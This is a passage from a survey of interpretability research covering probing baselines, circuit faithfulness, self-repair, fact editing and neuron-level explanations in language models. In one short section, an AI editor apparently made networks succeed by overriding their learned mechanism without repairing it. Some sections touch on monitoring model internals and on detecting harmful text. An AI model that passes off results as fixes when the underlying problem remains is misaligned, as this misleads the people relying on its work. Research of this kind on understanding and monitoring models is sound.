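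The proposed remedy is to compare each finding with a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is that the architecture would produce the result without any learning. To test it, researchers run the same analysis on many networks of the same design with random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means random networks rarely do as well.

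This test changes the conclusions of some familiar probing experiments. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not reliably beat the same probes on 100 randomised versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers. Other probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's initial representations of the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing these through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

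A probe can correctly detect information in a random network. The word "terrible" usually signals a bad review, for example, and random layers scramble the words without erasing them. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that a layer has learned to compute the information. Other claims need other comparisons, such as shuffling the labels, randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained snapshot.

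Much of the evidence for localised heuristics is less exposed to this problem. A random network can't add, so a knockout couldn't lower its accuracy, and nobody could steer its sums from one final digit to another. Neuron labels are more exposed, because a long list of rules may match some neurons by chance. Running Nikankin and colleagues' labelling program on a randomised Llama3-8B would show how many neurons get a label this way.

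Interventions can mislead too. The salmon paper cites a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that methods for aligning an algorithm with a network's activations can succeed on random networks. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks, but their result is different because they had picked networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

Many of the improvements to methods proposed so far are statistical controls, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, so improving the methods often means adding statistics. Shi and colleagues, for example, compared published circuits with random selections of parts. A false positive is a fault in the method, and it doesn't settle whether the trained network has a localised mechanism that a better test would find.

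### What the faithfulness score depends on

Ablating connections instead of components pushed the John-and-Mary circuit's score above 100%, and other choices of method also affect the score. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The circuit scored higher on the template "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" than on the same template with "Mary and John". It also scored higher when the researchers calculated the replacement averages from more sentences.

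The percentage of the full model's logit gap that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's gap between the two names is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 3 on the first and 2 on the second (invented numbers). Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%.

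Bayat Makou and colleagues found a larger effect in their copying task. If a circuit includes one connection from head P to head Q, a strict test keeps only that connection, but a common shortcut keeps every connection that leaves P. The shortcut raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can appear to work because of connections outside it.

Benchmarks such as MIB compare search methods under a fixed procedure, but a method that scores well may still find a different circuit from other methods. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two fast relatives of attribution patching on six tasks and five models. One of them, EAP-IG, comes from the family of methods that does best on MIB. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more,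 at 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Miller and colleagues also tested three search methods on tiny hard-coded transformers, where the correct circuit is known. All three methods recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the search. The correct circuit also depends on the behaviour being explained. A circuit for choosing between John and Mary need not include the parts that decide a name should come next, but a circuit for producing the whole answer should. Scores may therefore differ because the circuits are meant to explain different things. This is a reason to distrust percentages reported without that context, but not to conclude that nothing is localised. The disagreement between EAP-IG and its rival is harder to explain this way, because both methods try to estimate the effect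 of patching.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

The order of the names affected Chen and colleagues' search as well as Miller and colleagues' scores. When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using the three-connection path, it found no good circuit for the John-and-Mary task as a whole, but it found good ones for each order of names separately. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, where they traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many.

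The method starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it splits the running state into the contributions of earlier components along particular directions. It removes the most influential contributions until the head stops attending to the word it had attended to, and calls those contributions signals. It then repeats the process for the components that produced the signals. This takes a single run of the model and no second prompt.

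The circuits fell into clear groups, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received different signals in different groups, so the models seem to have more than one way of identifying the right name. When Franco and colleagues gave the task in four languages, the circuits shared many components but often with different signals, and related languages had more similar circuits.

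An average over all these prompts could mix several mechanisms and describe none of them accurately. This is a reason not to speak of "the" circuit for a task, or to name a head as an explanation without specifying what information it receives. Localisation is still possible, since each prompt has a traceable circuit, but the tracing is far from a full explanation. Automatically written descriptions fitted 63% of the signals in GPT-2 better than chance, and only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

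For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of components with the highest scores, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples. When they scored components with EAP-IG, this shared set made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But removing a task's shared set reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' sets did. The circuits were consistent within each task but not specific to it, mainly because the circuits for all the tasks contained many of the same MLP layers.

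Individual neurons gave the opposite result. The shared neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit, yet removing them damaged their own task far more than removing another task's neurons did. Whole layers are evidently too coarse a unit for finding a heuristic. A bag of heuristics should produce this low reuse of neurons, because "226 − 68" and "31 − 5" fall under different rules and should use partly different neurons. A fairer test of localisation would measure reuse among calculations that fall under the same rule.

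### One fact in one task

The most specific localisation so far is of stored facts, which are not heuristics but can be tested the same way. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the neurons and heads a model uses for a single fact in a single type of question. For example, a model may have to name the capital of France, pick it from a list, or judge whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true.

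Their search adjusts a switch for every neuron and head to minimise

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

Each term is a penalty. The necessity term is low if switching off the selected parts reduces the right answer to chance. The sufficiency term is low if, after the researchers replace "France" with meaningless characters, restoring only the selected parts' original activations brings the answer back. The specificity term penalises any effect on other facts or on the same fact in other types of question, and the sparsity term penalises large selections.

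In OLMo-2-7B, an open model, switching off the parts selected for naming a country's official language reduced accuracy on that question by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on other facts and other types of question changed by at most 8%. Restoring the selected activations recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name. These results, measured on wordings the search had not used, come close to supporting the strong claim of localisation.

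An experiment that did not search for components also suggests that recall of facts depends on the type of question. Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 training snapshots. If the model kept one copy of each fact, it should be able to recall a fact from one type of question in any other type it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, it could not do so when expected. This separation is not universal, since Naganna and colleagues found arithmetic neurons that serve symbols, words and code.

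The search rewards specificity, so finding specific sets shows that they exist, but not that the model is organised around them. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other sets might support the same fact in the same type of question. A control modelled on the dead salmon study would test whether the search can also separate two arbitrary groups of wordings of one question. If it can, the apparent link to question types would mean much less.

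Whether the selected parts are necessary also depends on how the model reaches its answer. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts selected for facts about landmarks reduced accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it first reasoned in writing. For a different type of question, removing the selected parts reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11 to 31% for reasoned ones. The model apparently reaches the same fact through several sets of parts when it reasons first, so a set that is necessary for a direct answer may not be needed for a reasoned one.

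## What happens to a heuristic when the located part is removed or edited?

When researchers switch off a component to see what it does, later components often partly restore the answer. This self-repair breaks the usual assumption that the rest of the network carries on as before. Editing a component to make it do something new raises a different problem, because the edit can succeed even if that component had little to do with the original behaviour.

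### How later components make up for a loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and rerun everything after it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information they use.

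To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect in a normal run. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, let the run continue, and recorded the direct effects again. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

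Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, and this compensation is called self-repair. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average, but on some tokens it overcompensated, so the model did better without a head that normally helped.

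### Why networks repair themselves

The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout causes backups to form, because it rewards networks that have them.

One cause is the normalisation step before the final logits, which divides the running state by a number S proportional to its length. A useful head often pushes the state in the same direction as other components do, so removing it makes the state shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that is left:

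change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5 (invented numbers), the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. More than half of the expected loss of 0.5 has disappeared, although no later component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The ratio also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, and in every case when they set the output to zero.

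Another cause is that a later component no longer has an earlier one's output to correct. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, so there was no fixed repair circuit.

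Some later heads also take over the missing head's job. When GPT-2 has to choose between John and Mary, "backup" heads start copying the right name if the usual heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that layers treat the running state as a draft of the answer and correct its remaining errors, so a later head will do a missing head's job if it can. Consistent with this, the backup heads began copying names when they were given the running state that the usual heads receive. But the network doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that look back at the previous token or continue a repeated sequence, so the idea doesn't fit every part of the network.

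More recent work suggests that correction is a normal part of how many models operate. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the running state, without ablating anything. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. The effect was absent early in training and grew as training continued. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

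Much of the apparent repair may therefore be the network's ordinary correction between layers, which shrinks when a part is removed because there is less to correct. This can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern between neighbouring layers. The finding also affects researchers who label a neuron's role by the answers its outgoing vector promotes. They assume that the vector survives to the end of the network, but Patrawala and colleagues found that numbers were among the tokens that triggered the most corrections.

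### Compensation and redundancy

A model may also keep working after losing a component because another one was already doing the same job. This is redundancy, and it requires no change in the rest of the network. The table compares the two cases using invented numbers. Each number is the correct answer's logit minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
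|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: heads A and B each add 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Compensation: A adds 3, and B adds 2 only if A is missing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

If heads A and B are redundant, removing A leaves the answer correct but reduces the correct answer's lead by A's full contribution of 3. If B compensates for the loss of A, the lead falls by only 1. In that case, removing B alone has no effect, but removing both heads reveals A's contribution. To tell that B has changed its behaviour, researchers need to compare its direct effect before and after they remove A.

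Both effects make a single ablation a poor measure of how much a component contributes, as in the arithmetic knockouts. McGrath and colleagues add that the network may compensate most for the more important components. The problem is less serious for a search that only has to decide which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually stand out even after partial repair, while borderline ones may be wrongly included or excluded. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation at its original value.

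McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the answer should be attributed to the layer that normally produces it or to the parts that would compensate if that layer were removed. An explanation of what the model does on an ordinary input should surely name the layer that normally produces the answer. Ablation shows how a damaged network behaves, and some of that behaviour may never occur in the intact network on any real input.

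### Heads whose removal improves the model

Removing a component sometimes improves the model. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such cases in three models with about 3 billion weights each. For each model and task, they switched off each attention head in turn on one set of questions and selected the ten heads whose removal helped most. They then tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three of these heads and chose the best. Finally, they tested that combination on new questions.

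Accuracy rose in all 12 model-task pairs. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. On the same task, Llama-3.2-3B went from 68.0% to 74.3% and Qwen2.5-3B from 89.5% to 90.9%. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 percentage points. Some of these reflect only a few answers. For example, SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points in writing code comes from 8 problems out of 500.

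The researchers found heads that interfere with arithmetic, although the title might suggest that they had located the capability itself. The model does arithmetic better without these heads, so the capability must lie elsewhere. The experiment does not show what the removed heads compute or whether removing them harms other tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues do offer a possible explanation, which they prove for a much simpler model with three attention heads. It learns two tasks at once. In task A the correct output is b·V, and in task B it is a·U + c·W, where U, V and W are inputs that are randomly 1 or −1. The input U is also present in task A, but there it is irrelevant. The model has to give U the same weight w in both tasks. Once it has learned the right weights for V and W, its average squared errors are

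error on A = w², error on B = (w − a)²

Training on both tasks gives the compromise w = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each. Training from very small random weights provably concentrates each input in one head. There is a 4/9 chance that the head for U handles neither V nor W. In that case, removing the head sets w to zero, which eliminates the error on task A but quadruples the error on task B to a².

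In this small model, U sits in a single head and acts like a heuristic that helps with one kind of problem but leads to errors on another. The proof depends on a design that keeps the three inputs separate, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the same happens in the language models they tested. A natural check would be to look for tasks on which those models do worse when the heads are removed.

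### Where a fact is and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests the assumption that the best layer to edit when changing a fact is the layer that holds it. It uses 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and locates each one by causal tracing, a form of denoising. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. If the probability recovers when the original activations are restored in a few neighbouring layers, those layers must carry information about the fact.

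To change each fact they used ROME, a method that rewrites part of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by

edit success = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, their correlation with edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

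Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to rephrased prompts. The tests also included erasing facts, strengthening them, and using other editing methods. Tracing helped most when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, which closely resembles tracing itself, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

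Tracing may put facts in the wrong place, or it may correctly show where the information is during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can control the answer. Hase and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since all layers add to one running state, a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

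The second reading also explains the high success rate better. Edits work in almost every layer, so we can't use their success to determine which map of the facts is correct, although this is a popular way of checking. The experiment therefore leaves open where the facts are. If edits worked only in a few layers, and tracing pointed to others, we would have reason to doubt the tracing.

### Two ways to stop a model from looping

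*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, November 2026) shows the same thing with much smaller edits. Kundu repeated experiments in which Takehi and colleagues had given a language model another network's weights and asked it to improve that network. Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 for the edits.

One test used small networks that play control games. In one game a car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill, but the network had learned to push right at every step and never reached the top. Claude received the weights, the game's source code and a record of one failed attempt, and had to reply with edits without testing them. All five replies raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. For a second network, which hovered a lunar lander instead of landing it, five replies raised the rate from 0% to between 68% and 86%.

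Claude correctly diagnosed what was wrong, for example that the car network's output always favoured pushing right. But all ten edits replaced the learned rule instead of repairing it, by building a well-known solution to the game into a few of the network's units. Nine switched the old units off, and the tenth left them in place but gave the new rule so much influence that they no longer mattered. The tenth edit changed only 1.5% of the weights, so a small edit doesn't necessarily repair the original mechanism.

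The other test used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that tends to get stuck repeating "Wait" until it reaches the length limit. On 500 mathematics problems it scored 6.7%, and 93.3% of its answers reached the limit. Every answer it finished was correct. Kundu, Takehi and colleagues report that their editor, GPT-6 Astra, traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the running state. Removing that direction raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%.

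Claude's best edit raised the score to 58.1% by changing 6,144 weights at the output end of the model. It made "Wait" less likely, made the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely, and multiplied all logits by 0.68, which makes the choice of each token more random. Kundu tested the scaling alone and got 20.9%, so it accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain. Neither editor could improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, which suggests that both removed an obstacle in Qwen rather than adding mathematical ability.

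The two edits acted at different points. Kundu found that the internal difference between looping and finished answers was almost at right angles to the output directions Claude had changed. Both edits still worked, because a habit of writing "Wait" has to pass through the output layer wherever it begins. The success of an edit, whether at the output or in layers 15 and 19, therefore isn't enough to show that the habit starts there.

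### What an edit can show about location

Wang and Veitch (2025) illustrate this problem clearly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier researchers had identified the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with random sets of 16 heads, truthfulness improved much less. By the usual standards, this was strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

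They then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find, which they trained on pairs of true and false answers. This edit worked about as well at the chosen heads as retraining all the model's attention layers, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full retraining, and none of those five had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads kept a small advantage only on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores given answers instead of writing its own.

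The first comparison went wrong because the edit was too weak. When an edit fails, the rule may still be in the edited part, since the edit may be poor, later components may have repaired the damage, or another part may hold a copy. When an edit succeeds, the new behaviour may have come from the edit's training. Wang and Veitch trained their edit on 6,560 pairs of answers, which can supply plenty of new information. A head could pass this information to the rest of the network without having held any of it before.

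Edits that use only what the network already contains are better evidence. For instance, one edit steered a sum towards a chosen last digit by giving neurons the activations they normally have for that digit. Showing that an equally well-tuned edit fails elsewhere in the network would be better evidence still.

How much this matters depends on what the location is for. Someone who only wants to stop a model from looping can use any edit that works. Someone who wants to monitor a few heads to see when the model is applying a rule needs the model to use those heads every time it applies the rule. Wang and Veitch argue that this requires the location to be unique, or at least necessary. Self-repair makes necessity hard to test, because a head can carry out the rule alone on every ordinary input and still seem dispensable when removed.

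## Are single neurons good units for explaining a network?

Researchers who look for a heuristic in particular neurons assume that a neuron does something they can describe. By 2023 many had stopped believing this and turned to features that a second network learns. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to describe than earlier work had suggested.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

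A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, illustrate it with a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short rule covers all four, so a researcher who sees the neuron activate learns little about what the network is doing.

Early attempts to label neurons went badly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, automatically written explanations worked for only about 1.7% of neurons, even by the most generous measure. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

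Superposition, the proposal that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, seemed to explain these failures. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that superposition appeared when each feature of the data occurred rarely. This makes sense because two features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little risk of confusion. They added that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed to be rare in large language models.

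If this is how networks store concepts, the meaningful unit is a direction across many neurons. Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. Each autoencoder computes its features f from the activations x:

f = g(W·(x − b) + c)

Training sets the matrix W and the offsets b and c. The function g typically replaces negative values with zero, and a second matrix rebuilds x from f. Ideally, the dictionary of features has one entry for each of the overlapping directions.

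The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to unrelated things even without superposition. For example, a network with two neurons and two features could represent "French" by raising the activation of both neurons, and "poetry" by raising one and lowering the other. Both neurons would then respond to both features. This isn't superposition, because there are no more features than neurons and the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

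Sparse autoencoders also have drawbacks. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit of features requires autoencoders at many layers, which may make the predictions even worse. A single concept can also split into several narrower features, so autoencoders don't guarantee clean units either.

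### Circuits of neurons and circuits of features

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University compared neurons and features directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that earlier comparisons had not tested neurons fairly. Researchers had usually compared features with the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output. Each of those numbers is a sum over every neuron in the layer, so it is unlikely to have a clear meaning. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

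The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Arora and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They then tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs. Besides faithfulness, they calculated

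completeness = (score without the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that nothing outside it can do the job.

They also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. Their method, RelP, treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed for a given input. For example, it freezes the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation step. It needs only one backward pass. With this method, about 200 of the model's roughly 450,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

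Arora and colleagues then examined how the chat version of the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used learned features to find the same groups in another model.

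Strengthening, suppressing or reversing a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

The steering results are good evidence that the labels roughly describe what these neurons do. They are weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because the researchers picked the 23 neurons partly for being easy to interpret. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

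### How many jobs a neuron has

In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the network's running state, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of incoming weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so when the gate is open, the neuron may add its outgoing vector to the running state or subtract it. For example, if g·x is 3 and u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts their jobs separately.

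In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often alongside smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. Each new input is linked to an earlier one, whereas superposition would pair concepts because they don't interfere, whatever their meaning.

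Some of the evidence comes from image models. The classic example of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now thinks this interpretation was wrong, because no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car. When Cammarata improved the architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 or 100%, with the same model size and training data. A shortage of neurons is therefore unlikely to be what made the original neurons hard to interpret.

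This also suggests that a result about one network's neurons may not apply to another's. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, another early image model, neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Both findings can be true if older designs produce messier neurons.

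### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's percentages depend on judgements about what counts as one job. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), relies more on measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token.

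They first asked how many activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2.00 (an invented figure), it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by nearly 6%.

In a bag of heuristics, many weak effects could matter together even if none matters alone. The experiment removed all the weak activations at once, and the damage was modest. But the strongest neurons differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that the model could work with only 8% of its neurons. Averaging over ordinary text could also hide the loss of a rule the model seldom uses.

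Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. For example, one neuron that responds to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by connections is more relevant to heuristics than grouping by topic, because texts on different subjects may require the same computation.

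AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text will rarely resemble what the neuron detects. Passages on a closely related subject would be harder to rule out.

In a stricter test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the activations. Suppose, for illustration, that removing them does 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 can be undone. The predicted values would then undo about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. A vague description would be unlikely to do so well, though part of the neuron's effect remains unexplained.

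### What a neuron adds to the output

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, looks instead at what a neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. The inputs alone make the neuron look polysemantic, and an automated description of them doesn't mention the name.

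Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could respond to ten unrelated subjects and still pass their test, as long as it never contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a relative of the logit lens that takes later layers into account. It uses gradients, averaged over many positions in text, to estimate how a change in the running state affects what comes afterwards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients from some positions corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, so they didn't rely on the lens alone.

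Moving the outputs showed that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The vector may still not last to the end of the network, given the corrections between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which counts against the strong localisation claim that a few components are necessary. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. A mechanism can evidently be widely distributed and still have parts that people can read, so distribution alone is a poor reason to treat the network as an indivisible whole.

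In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses of neurons. They chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, and these generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's vector to the running state steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons have a practical advantage over autoencoders because they need no extra training, but the classifiers' better detection suggests that one neuron seldom captures a whole concept.

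### Thresholds, texts and larger models

Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the cutoff determines whether it counts as responding to one thing or three. In a few small samples limited to strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

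Errors in interpreting neurons can make them look like worse units of explanation than they are. An automated tool attributed several unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it considered only the preceding text, while the neuron often predicted that "boat" would come next. The opposite error is also possible, because a person who expects a common theme can find one in almost any list of texts. Blind tests such as Goodfire's are therefore a better guide than inspection.

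Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the share that have one main job. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles will have one in only 81% of neurons. Even then, the two jobs may be unrelated. This is more of a problem for giving a neuron a single label than for tracing a circuit on a given input, where only one pole is active.

Another objection is that the results may depend on which texts were used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it works in new situations, and asks which documents Goodfire used. The post lists kinds of text that might give different results: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, strings known to cause strange behaviour, developers' instructions,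 and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A simple test would be whether people can predict the model's behaviour better from the explanation than from the prompt alone.

The post proposes these tests but reports no results, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions fail. Goodfire partly answers the objection. Its agents used their descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which probably wouldn't have been possible if the descriptions only summarised familiar examples. However, this doesn't establish what else might activate those neurons, particularly in the unusual cases where a heuristic fails.

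The sparsity result may also differ in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's standard to 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Goodfire's model needed only 7.8% (320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts), but Goodfire left untouched one additional expert that is active for every token.

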